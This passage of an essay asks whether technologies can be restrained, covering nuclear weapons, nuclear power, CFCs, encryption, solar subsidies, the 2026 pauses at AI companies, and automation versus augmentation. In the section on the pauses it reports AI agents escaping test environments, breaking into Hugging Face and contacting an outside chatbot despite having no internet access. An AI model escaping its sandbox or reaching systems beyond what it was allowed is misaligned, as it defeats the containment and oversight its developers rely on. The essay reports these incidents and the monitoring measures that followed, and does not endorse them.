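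### Can people lose the ability to build a bomb?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argued that people could, in a qualified sense, uninvent a technology, though this is often said to be impossible. Their argument depends on a distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge, which Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes from them. Explicit knowledge is whatever people can put into words or symbols, and therefore store and copy in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge is what they have not written down and perhaps can't, such as a designer's sense of which simplifications in a calculation are safe.

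MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from the history of how nuclear weapons spread, and from designers' recollections, that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing them. If design work stopped and the designers trained no successors, a government that wanted the bomb again would have to do something closer to reinventing it than copying it.

Britain's experience supports them. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain still took from January 1947 to October 1952 to build and test its own bomb. The United States later lost some of its knowledge. Around 2000 it needed to make more of a secret material, code-named Fogbank, for an old warhead, but it had kept few records of how to make it, and most of the people who knew how had left. Engineers spent years and tens of millions of dollars recovering the process. They found that the original material had depended on an impurity that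 its makers didn't know was important.

An experiment in the 1960s suggests the opposite. According to Nautilus' *How three students designed an atomic bomb*, the Livermore laboratory in California recruited young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons and asked them to design one from unclassified sources. Within about three years they had a design that experts judged workable. But they didn't have to build it, and most of the difficulty of making a bomb is in producing the uranium or plutonium and machining the parts.

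Losing tacit knowledge would therefore probably delay a new bomb by years rather than prevent it. The delay could still be valuable if it gave inspectors time to notice the work. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats disarmament as unmaking a whole system of materials, skills and institutions, because removing only the warheads leaves the means to replace them.

This kind of forgetting offers less protection against AI systems that already exist. A trained model is a file of numbers, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it without the skills of the people who trained it. Training a better model still takes skills that people learn from one another.

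### Nuclear power in the United States

The United States slowed its expansion of nuclear power but did not abandon the technology. Utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors in the 1970s and 1980s and built very few afterwards. The country still has more reactors than any other and gets nearly a fifth of its electricity from them.

The losses from this restraint are uncertain. AI Impacts' table of cases, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, estimates that countries lost $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year by resisting nuclear power. Elsewhere, AI Impacts estimates that the United States alone could save tens of billions of dollars a year by replacing coal with nuclear power. Much of the benefit would come from cleaner air, which utilities cannot charge for.

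Regulators did most of the enforcing, under pressure from local opponents and, later, from a public frightened by accidents. According to AI Impacts, safety oversight has made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. Inflation and high interest rates also raised costs in the 1970s, and demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had expected, so regulation is probably not solely to blame.

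The restraint then reinforced itself. At first, each doubling of nuclear capacity cut the cost per kilowatt by a constant fraction. After about 1970, utilities built fewer plants and engineers had fewer chances to try new designs, so the industry learned less about building cheaply and safely. Two new reactors that opened at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost more than twice the original estimate. Coal and gas were available throughout, which is consistent with the determinist reply. But the decision to hold nuclear power back partly caused the gap between it and its substitutes.

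### Ozone-depleting chemicals

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were excellent refrigerants because they don't burn and aren't very poisonous. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. The United States banned them from most spray cans in 1978. In 1985 British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed in Montreal to halve production. They soon agreed to phase out CFCs entirely, which rich countries did in the 1990s and poorer ones by 2010.

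Governments enforced the agreement partly by restricting trade with countries that stayed out, while a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. Cheating is easier to detect than with biological weapons, because CFCs can be measured in the air. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one CFC were rising. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

In 1987 many uses of CFCs had no good substitute, which weakens the determinist argument that CFCs could be banned because substitutes existed. DuPont, the largest producer, had largely stopped looking for alternatives in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and resumed the search in 1986, when it seemed likely again. The prospect of a ban therefore helped to create the substitutes that made the ban practical. People gave up CFCs but kept their refrigerators, so the ban redirected the industry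 as a whole. Some of the replacements turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut those too.

### Strong encryption

The American government had much less success with encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. For years it treated strong encryption software as a munition and let companies export only weak versions, typically with keys of 40 binary digits. Such a key has 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, possible values. In 1997 a graduate student at Berkeley found a 40-digit key in three and a half hours by using about 250 computers to try the possibilities. A 128-digit key has about 3 × 10²⁶ times as many possible values, far too many to search.

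In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a strong encryption program that soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated him for three years but never charged him. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would have encrypted telephone calls while letting officials obtain the key, but hardly anyone wanted it. In January 2000 the government dropped most of its restrictions on exporting encryption.

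Strong encryption is the determinist's best case among these examples, because online shopping and banking needed it, there was no substitute for it, and copying a program cost almost nothing. The export rules still left many foreign users of American software with weak encryption for years. Their effects outlasted the rules themselves. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could still trick many websites into using the old export-grade keys.

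### Redirection through subsidy

Governments can also change the course of technology by paying for an alternative. In 2000, when solar panels were far too expensive to compete with coal, a German law guaranteed their owners about 50 euro cents per kilowatt-hour for twenty years. Other countries offered similar support, and Chinese manufacturers, with help from their own government, built huge factories to meet the demand.

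This worked because solar panels get cheaper as companies make more of them. If the cost falls by about 20 per cent each time cumulative output doubles, which is roughly what has happened, then after ten doublings it is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

of its original level. Ten doublings mean about a thousand times as much output, and somebody has to buy the expensive early panels. German electricity customers paid for many of them.

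The subsidies almost certainly made solar power cheap sooner. It is less clear that they changed the eventual outcome, since the smaller market for satellites and remote sites might eventually have made it cheap without them. So far, solar power has mostly added to the world's energy supply rather than replacing other sources, and the world burned much more coal in 2024 than in 2000. Still, a subsidy is much easier to sustain than a ban, because a country can subsidise an alternative without needing its rivals to give anything up.

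### How well does the determinist reply hold up?

| | Advantage forgone | Substitute | Who enforced it | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | Small and slow | In vitro fertilisation, donors | National laws, medical profession | Since the late 1990s |
| Recombinant DNA | Large | None for the method | Scientists themselves | About 7 months, then safety rules |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful | Nuclear weapons | Each government, without inspectors | Since 1969 in the US; the USSR cheated |
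| Nuclear weapons, in states that gave them up | Large | An ally's protection, in some cases | Domestic politics, superpowers, inspectors | Decades |
| US nuclear power | Billions of dollars a year | Coal and gas | Regulators, local opponents | Since the 1970s, in part |
| CFCs | Moderate | Few at first, good ones later | Governments, with trade penalties | Since 1987 |
| Strong encryption | Large and quick | None | US government | Until 2000, with many leaks |

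Cloning, American nuclear power and encryption fit the reply well. Recombinant DNA fits only because the reply allows for delay. The CFC case technically fits, but a determinist judging by the chemicals available in 1987 might well have predicted that the ban would fail. Sweden and South Africa fit poorly, unless a lack of urgent enemies counts as a substitute for nuclear weapons. If "substitute" can mean anything that made restraint bearable, no case could disprove the reply.

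Another case from AI Impacts suggests that the size of the advantage matters less than who receives it. In a human challenge trial, researchers vaccinate volunteers and then deliberately infect them, which gives an answer sooner than waiting for people to catch the disease. AI Impacts estimates that such trials might have brought covid vaccines more than a month earlier and saved many thousands of lives, but nobody ran a covid vaccine challenge trial until companies had won approval for several vaccines by the usual methods.

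Ethics committees decide whether such trials can go ahead. AI Impacts points out that committee members will be blamed for a death in a trial they approved, but not for deaths that an earlier vaccine would have prevented. The companies might also have earned little more from a vaccine that came a month sooner. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases, because a benefit spread across society may not give any one person or company much incentive to pursue it. It expects the value of AI to be easier to capture than that of nuclear power or geoengineering, so these precedents are less encouraging for anyone who hopes to restrain AI.

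### Which cases do people remember?

Maas thinks people underestimate how often governments hold back a technology, because the weapons they decided not to build are much less well known than those they built, such as the atomic bomb. People may also misread the cases they do know by assuming that a government gave up a technology only because it would never have worked. Maas has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint and abandonment. One is a ten-year American military programme to develop "machines that think", which the Pentagon's research agency dropped in the early 1990s in favour of more applied computing.

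This list can't show how often societies hold back technologies, because nobody knows how many they considered and then built. Lists of multiple discoveries have the same problem. Some of the examples, including nuclear-powered aircraft and French hovertrains, look more like commercial or technical failures than restraint. Maas suggests that American drivers turned away from electric cars in the early twentieth century partly because petrol cars seemed more masculine, but poor batteries are at least as good an explanation. He also cites a 250-year ban on firearms in Japan, but historians have found that the shogunate controlled guns without eliminating them, and that many villages kept them to scare off animals.

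Secrecy creates the opposite bias. A list of successful restraint compiled in 1985 could have included Soviet biological weapons, because the Soviet Union was hiding its programme. If other countries have broken agreements without being caught, they still appear to have shown restraint.

Maas doesn't claim that history makes restraint of AI likely. Countries and companies found it easier to hold back a technology on their own when it would take a long time to develop, might not succeed and offered nothing profitable to sell in the meantime, when one institution controlled the work, or when the public disliked it. He thinks these conditions are weaker or absent for AI. AI Impacts adds that a data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one updating a search engine, whereas nobody can hide the construction of a nuclear power station for long.

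### Calls to slow AI in 2026

Anthropic had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but it dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is what we would expect if the competition argument is right.

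In late July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described their difficulty as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by carrying on, whatever the others do, even if all of them would prefer to slow down together.

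The government had already forced some delays. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. President Trump nevertheless opposed a general slowdown. On 26 September he said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and three days later he vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026).

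By then Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He returned to the subject on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He rejects a halt as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely. He wants a slower pace instead, set by law.

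### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI slowed down without waiting for its rivals. In July its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The company also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. In August it announced that it had taken a two-week pause from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons.

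OpenAI used the two-week pause to strengthen its safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that under the new rules, monitoring software should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and staff must stop the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A few days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic had said it wouldn't need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

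OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. Later that month, an agent in training escaped an environment that was supposed to have no internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training of its most advanced models again and said it expected to need further pauses as the technology developed, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene*. By 23 October it had resumed training, with the models cut off from the internet. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that, in the meantime, OpenAI had its own agents attack the few connections it had left open for purposes such as logging, and they found a weakness in almost every one.

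OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did worse in safety tests. But on 17 November the company released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reported. So shelving the earlier model delayed the next step in public capability by only weeks.

Anthropic's delay is more surprising, because no incident prompted it. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large amount of data. He wanted time to protect the next model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, or how well its behaviour matches what people intend. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz,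 2026) reports that Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

Amodei called six weeks a substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, Anthropic gave up a real advantage. But smaller-scale research continues during the pause and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), though more than 100 employees are moving to safety and security work.

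Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and that the company decides when its own safeguards are good enough. In a legal filing in October, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month. The blogger believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk, but notes that its products kept coming out on schedule.

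The delay is also small given how fast Anthropic is moving. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If that pace held and Anthropic stopped all progress for six weeks, it would still make as much progress in the other 46 weeks of the year as it would have made in 92 weeks at the old pace.

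### Proposals for a common limit

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree not to exceed a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) describes how they might measure capability. One option is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text and is closely related to the loss in scaling laws. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, where lower is better. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they would be.

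Such a limit would be hard to enforce. Companies test their models on different data, so their scores aren't comparable, and later training can make a model more capable without changing its first-stage score. Pachocki therefore wants companies to combine several measures and agree on common standards.

Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, endorsed evolving limits on 30 November. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control of the future, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei made a similar conditional promise in his essay that day, writing that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people couldn't build AI safely. Altman and Brockman also complained that OpenAI had paused in September at a "real competitive cost", without knowing whether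 its rivals followed similar standards.

All the companies did was delay and move some staff and computing power towards safety. The pauses show that a company can slow down on its own when it fears losing control of its models or having them stolen, but not that it would give up a system it considered safe and profitable. Berg's letter in 1974 asked every laboratory in the world to hold back at once, whereas each pause in 2026 bound only the company that announced it.

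## Is the choice between AI that assists workers and AI that replaces them a real one?

Pausing AI research affects when powerful AI arrives, but people might also influence what kind arrives, even if they can't prevent it. A system can automate a task by doing it in a worker's place, or augment workers by making them more productive at it. Barnett and colleagues call this a "false choice" because they think AI that replaces workers will eventually become dominant whatever anyone prefers. Their critics think governments, companies and researchers can still favour AI that assists people. Two well-known studies of earlier machines show how much people can influence a design.

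### How the bicycle got its form

The fashionable bicycle of the 1870s was the penny-farthing, whose rider sat above an enormous front wheel. The pedals turned this wheel directly, so a bigger wheel carried the rider further with each turn but also meant a longer fall. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, object to histories in which each design leads naturally to the next. The penny-farthing had several rivals in the 1880s, and manufacturers sold some of the safer versions with high wheels. Lawson's Bicyclette, which in hindsight looks like an ancestor of the modern bicycle, was a commercial failure.

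Pinch and Bijker explain the outcome by what the bicycle meant to different groups. Daring young men liked the high wheel. Custom discouraged women from riding it, and in 1885 a magazine told a young lady that riding a bicycle was not in itself sinful and might be excusable if she had no other way to get to church. Some people hated bicycles enough to throw stones at cyclists.

John Dunlop introduced the air tyre in 1888 to reduce vibration, but it succeeded as a way to go faster. According to UMSL's *The Social Construction*, a university summary of Pinch and Bijker's study, few people liked the tyre, and sporting cyclists did not care about vibration. Then riders on air tyres proved so fast that their competitors needed a considerable head start, and soon no serious racer used anything else. Pinch and Bijker say this outcome was not logically necessary, because people could have decided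 that speed on a track was a poor test of a bicycle.

Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, criticise this approach for treating the groups as equals and assuming that everyone who mattered took part. The approach therefore can't explain why one group's view won, and it may miss people who were kept out. Rosen (1993), in *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, also questions whether the approach deals adequately with conflict between groups.

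The physics also mattered more than a purely social account suggests. Air tyres were faster whatever cyclists thought, although it was cyclists who decided that speed was important. In 1933 Francis Faure broke a long-standing speed record on a recumbent bicycle, which the rider pedals lying back. The next year cycling's governing body excluded recumbents from its races, and they have been rare since. A group with enough authority can therefore keep a faster design out of general use, at least when nobody's income or safety depends on it.

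### Who controls the machine tool?

In 1946–47 engineers at General Electric built record-playback, a system for automating the machine tools that cut metal into parts. A skilled machinist made the first part while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. In the rival system, numerical control, a programmer describes the part mathematically and turns the description into commands for the cutting tool. The US Air Force and MIT worked on numerical control from 1949 to 1959. The historian David Noble, in *Social Choice in Machine Design*, says that the military spent $62 million developing it, and that the early machines performed poorly and cost too much for small firms.

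In *Forces of Production* (1984), Noble used this case to challenge the idea that technology develops independently of human choices. Record-playback left much of the control with machinists, whereas numerical control moved it to an office where managers could supervise the programmers. He argued that managers preferred numerical control for this reason, and that the Air Force created a market for it before it was cost-effective.

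The Air Force had a technical reason too. It wanted aircraft parts with complicated curves that were very hard to cut by hand, and a recorder can only copy what a machinist can do. The main dispute, though, is about what numerical control did to workers. Kuttner, the president of a toolmaking company, wrote in the *New York Review of Books* that fewer than 10 per cent of the installed machines were in the aerospace plants Noble studied, where one person programmed and another ran the machine. Most of the machines were in small workshops, where he thought they raised the machinist's skill. The journalist James Fallows, writing in the same publication, admired Noble's history but found the claim that automation almost inevitably deskills workers much less persuasive.

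Noble makes a good case that managers and the military influenced which system was funded. But the machine alone did not determine whether workers lost skill. Record-playback needed a skilled machinist mainly to make the first part, so it could have reduced the number of workers even though it relied on their knowledge.

### What steers invention?

The economist John Hicks suggested in 1932 that when something becomes more expensive, people invent ways to use less of it. Daron Acemoglu and others later developed this idea into the theory of directed technical change. An inventor's expected profit is roughly

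profit per sale × number of sales − cost of research.

High wages increase what an employer will pay for a machine that saves labour, and a large workforce means more of these machines could be sold. These two effects can conflict, because when a certain kind of worker is scarce, employers will pay more to replace each one, but there are fewer to replace. Past research also makes further research in the same direction cheaper.

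The American Civil War provided a test by cutting off much of Britain's cotton supply. British mills turned to Indian cotton, which was harder to clean and prepare. The economist Walker Hanlon found that British inventors then patented many more machines for those stages. The war had causes unrelated to textile research, so the inventors' plans are unlikely to have caused the shortage. Similarly, car patents responded to fuel prices. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo also found that countries whose workforces were ageing faster adopted more industrial robots.

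Taxes can have the same effect as prices. In this invented example, a firm can have a job done by a worker or by a machine:

| | Cost before tax | Tax rate | Cost to the firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | 20 | 25% | 25.00 |
| Machine | 22 | 5% | 23.10 |

The firm buys the machine and saves 1.90, although the machine costs 2 more before tax. If the tax rates were equal, it would hire the worker. At these rates, it would pay up to 25/1.05, or about 23.81, before tax for a machine. Inventors can therefore sell machines that would otherwise lose money.

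Actual taxes on capital fall mostly on the income it earns, so comparing them with taxes on labour takes some calculation. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that labour in the United States faced an effective tax rate of 25.5 per cent, or 33.5 per cent counting the benefits people lose when they work. They put the rate on equipment and software at about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after a tax reform in 2017. About half of the fall up to the 2010s came from letting companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner. The full immediate deduction introduced in 2017 began to shrink in 2023, but Congress restored it in July 2025.

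Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital. They reasoned partly that people who lose a job often permanently earn less, a cost that the firm replacing them ignores. In their model, moving from the taxes of the 2010s to these rates would raise employment by 4 per cent and reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent.

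The best tax rate on capital would be lower than estimated if higher taxes greatly reduced saving. The evidence that saving responds only moderately comes from small economies such as Denmark and Catalonia. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the argument omits what cashiers go on to produce after self-checkout machines free them. This doesn't refute the 2020 model, which lets labour move to other tasks.

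The tax gap is good evidence that governments influence automation without intending to, but weaker evidence that they could prevent it, because even the ideal taxes would undo only a small part of it.

### The case for augmentation

In *Power and Progress* (2023), Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue that new technology has raised most people's wages only when it also created new work for them. They contrast this with "so-so automation", such as self-checkout machines, which displaces workers but hardly raises productivity. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 were doing new kinds of work, in occupations that did not exist in 1940.

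Acemoglu sets out four linked choices in Prospect's *AI's biggest secret* (2025): pursuing AGI or tools for people, automating tasks or creating new ones, building general models or models for one field, and competition or cooperation between countries. To support building tools, he cites the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider, who hoped in 1960 that people and computers would think together in ways that neither could alone. Researchers in that tradition produced the mouse, hyperlinks and the internet, so their work has been at least as fruitful commercially as the pursuit of human-like machines.

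He thinks companies favour automation because they already know how to sell it, because it makes managers less dependent on workers, and because many technologists believe machines should surpass people. He proposes taxing digital advertising, paying for the data that experts produce, and ending the tax advantage of capital. These measures could change what companies find profitable. His preference for models built for one field is riskier, since general models have improved quickly and the cost of training one can be spread over many uses.

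The economist Erik Brynjolfsson makes a related argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022). If machines had automated all the work of the ancient Greeks, he writes, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, clay pots and carts, but no vaccines or aeroplanes, because most of the gains since then came from doing new things. He also argues that workers can demand a share of what they help produce as long as they are needed. The trap in the title is that if machines replace them, they may lose both their income and the influence they would need to change the system.

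The Greek example shows that automating existing tasks isn't enough to make a society as rich as ours, but it doesn't show that people must do the new tasks. AGI could do those too if it matches people at everything.

### Why full automation might win anyway

Barnett and colleagues compare giving a cleaner a better vacuum or a robotic arm with building a robot that cleans the whole room by itself. Even with better tools, somebody still has to be in every room, whereas a company with robots could clean a thousand rooms at once without any cleaners.

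A remaining human task can limit how much AI increases a worker's output. If AI does 80 per cent of a job instantly but a person must do the other 20 per cent at the old speed, the person can do at most five times as much work as before. Full automation would remove this limit, but the last 20 per cent is likely to be the hardest to automate, so the limit may last a long time.

Chess suggests that people may not remain useful partners to AI. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won a tournament open to grandmasters and to any combination of people and machines. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. A 2024 review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Working together tended to improve results when the person was better than the AI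 and to worsen them when the AI was better. In most of these experiments people had little time to learn to use the AI, so practice might improve the results.

Drago replies that automation will create a market for tools that compete with it, because people who might lose their jobs will pay for tools that keep them employable. He suggests building AI that learns one person's judgement and works only for that person. There are far more individual workers than companies, so he expects makers of such tools to get feedback faster and improve their products sooner. He adds that these tools should be built now, while ordinary people still have money to spend.

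Drago's company makes this kind of AI and Mechanize works on automation, so both sides have a commercial interest. His argument is plausible for self-employed people, who choose their own tools, but weaker for employees, because employers compare the cost of assisted workers with the cost of machines. Suppose a worker earns 40,000 a year, a tool that assists the worker costs 2,000, and a machine can do the unaided worker's job for 10,000. The tool has to make the worker 4.2 times as productive to match the machine on cost, unless the worker accepts a pay cut. The more people want to stay employed, the more tools they will buy, but this demand doesn't guarantee that the tools will raise productivity that much.

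Laws can keep people in a job for longer. Autopilots do much of the flying on an airliner, but regulators still require two pilots. Barnett and colleagues would expect such rules to fail eventually because countries that keep them fall behind. The rules are more likely to fail in export industries than in local services such as schools and hospitals, where foreign rivals can't easily take the customers.

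### Can AI remain a tool?

A separate choice is whether AI only answers questions or also acts. In 2012 the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky used the term "tool AI" for software like Google Maps, which works out a route but leaves the driving to you. An agent pursues a goal by taking actions itself. Supporters of tool AI are mainly concerned about safety. A tool can still automate someone's job, as translation software does, so building only tools would not protect every worker.

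The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose a "Scientist AI" that has no goals of its own. One part would generate theories to explain the evidence, and another would use those theories to answer questions with probabilities rather than a single confident answer. The system could help with research. It could also estimate whether another system's proposed action would cause harm, so that a guard program could block the action. The July break-in by OpenAI's agents shows why such a guard might be useful.

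The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that the danger lies in combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very capable but neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre would allow powerful tools like it, and would use limits on computing power and strict legal liability to stop companies from combining all three.

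The classic reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen. His economic argument is that waiting for a person to approve each step is slow, so a trading program that needs approval will lose to one that doesn't. He also thinks agents can become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to examine, which experiments to run and how long to work on a problem. If he is right, a company that builds only tools will have slower and less capable systems.

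It's also easy to turn a tool into an agent. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, a developer published Auto-GPT, a program that repeatedly prompted the model for a next step, carried it out and fed back the result. Auto-GPT often got stuck, but building it required no change to the model. Anyone who releases a capable question-answering system therefore has to control how people connect it to other software, or accept that some people will turn it into an agent.

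Still, human approval is worth its cost when mistakes are expensive enough. Suppose a check costs $5 and reduces the chance of a serious mistake from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent. The check is worth paying for if a mistake would cost more than about $556. If agents become ten times as reliable and the check still catches nine mistakes in ten, that threshold rises to about $5,556. As agents improve, people would have less reason to check routine work but could still have good reason to check large payments or surgery. Checking only helps if people notice the mistakes, which gets harder when mistakes are rare and the work is too difficult for them to judge.

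### How people use AI at work

People already use AI in both ways. In February 2025 Anthropic classified about a million conversations with Claude and found that 57 per cent were augmentation, such as learning or improving a draft together, and 43 per cent were automation, where the user mostly handed over the task. By August automation was slightly ahead, at 49 per cent to 47, but in November augmentation led again, at 52 per cent to 45. These changes are small and go in both directions, so they don't show that either use is becoming dominant.

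Anthropic found in 2025 that automation made up about 77 per cent of Claude use by businesses that connect it to their own software. This supports the view that companies prefer to automate once they have built a system around AI. But Claude itself classified the uses, and a company can automate a task without replacing a worker.

AI agents have spread quickly but unevenly. In a McKinsey survey from mid-2025, 23 per cent of respondents said their organisation was expanding its use of agents in at least one area, and another 39 per cent were experimenting. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that new users of its programming agent let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent, as Gwern's argument predicts. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they seem to have replaced step-by-step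 approval with supervision rather than given up control.

Whether AI is used to automate work or to augment it may already affect employment. In August 2025 Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported, from American payroll records, that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to other workers. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate work, and there was no similar fall where they mostly used it to augment work. AI may not be the only cause, because technology companies were also hiring less after the pandemic boom, though the economists tried to allow for shocks that affected whole companies.

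### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Drago's proposal is a form of the differential technology development that Bostrom recommended. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues (2022) describe technologies worth speeding up because they make a dangerous technology safer to use, defend people against it, or provide its benefits more safely. Bengio's guard against harmful actions would be a defence, and a narrow medical AI might be a safer substitute for a general agent.

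The approach can help even if nobody can stop the dangerous technology. Suppose the technology is due in 10 years and the defence against it in 14, and that each year in between carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster. The total chance of disaster over those four years is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent. If extra research funding brings the defence forward by three years, the chance falls to 5 per cent. But if the research also brings the dangerous technology forward by three years, the gap is still four years and the chance stays at about 19 per cent.

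AI research often has this problem. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, partly motivated by safety, showed how to train AI systems using people's judgements of their behaviour. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT more helpful and less offensive, which also made it a far better product and attracted money to the whole industry. Drago argues that people can build better defences without first building better weapons, and that defensive computer security could come before new forms of attack. That is true of some defences, such as rewriting old software in safer programming languages, but less true of a program that finds security holes, because an attacker can use it too.

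There is good evidence that money can speed up a chosen technology. The economist Sabrina Howell compared small American energy companies that narrowly won a government research grant with others that narrowly missed one. An early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. Drago also cites the Apollo programme, which gave the makers of integrated circuits an early market. Neither case shows that a government can speed up a protective technology without speeding up a dangerous one.

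To test whether differential development works, researchers could fund some protective projects and not similar ones, as in Howell's comparison, then track whether the funded defences arrived sooner, whether people used them, and whether attackers or rival developers gained from the same research. It would help to define in advance which technologies count as protective, because people could otherwise apply the label to whatever turned out well.

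Augmentation would need a tougher test than renewable energy did. A better AI model can improve both the tool that assists a worker and the agent that replaces one, whereas cheaper solar panels don't improve coal power stations. Researchers could compare the cost and quality of work by people with AI against AI alone with each new generation of models. If people with AI kept their lead in some kinds of work for many years, Drago would have evidence that augmentation can compete. If the lead disappeared each time the models improved, as it did in chess, subsidies for augmentation would mainly have delayed the replacement of workers.

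## Does believing that AI is inevitable help to make it so?

A company deciding whether to build AI that replaces workers has to guess what its rivals will do. If the companies all expect one another to automate, they may all do so, and the guess will come true. In 1948 Robert Merton, the sociologist who later studied multiple discovery, used the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that becomes true because people act on it. His example was a rumour that a sound bank was about to fail, which led depositors to withdraw so much money that the bank did fail.

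Technology and Society quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who think the belief that technology drives history has consequences when influential people hold it, even though it may be false. Showing that belief in AI's inevitability helps to make it so would require evidence that the belief changed what people did, and that AI would otherwise have come later, in another form or not at all.

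### How expectations about rivals can decide the outcome

Suppose that two companies can each build a risky AI system or hold back. The numbers are invented and show what each outcome is worth to one of them:

| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Company holds back | 10 | 0 |
| Company builds | 8 | 4 |

If *q* is the chance that the rival builds, holding back is worth 10(1 − *q*) on average, and building is worth 8(1 − *q*) + 4*q*. Building is better when *q* is above 1/3, so two companies that trust each other to hold back will do so and get 10 each. If each expects the other to build, both will build and get 4 each, and both will have predicted correctly.

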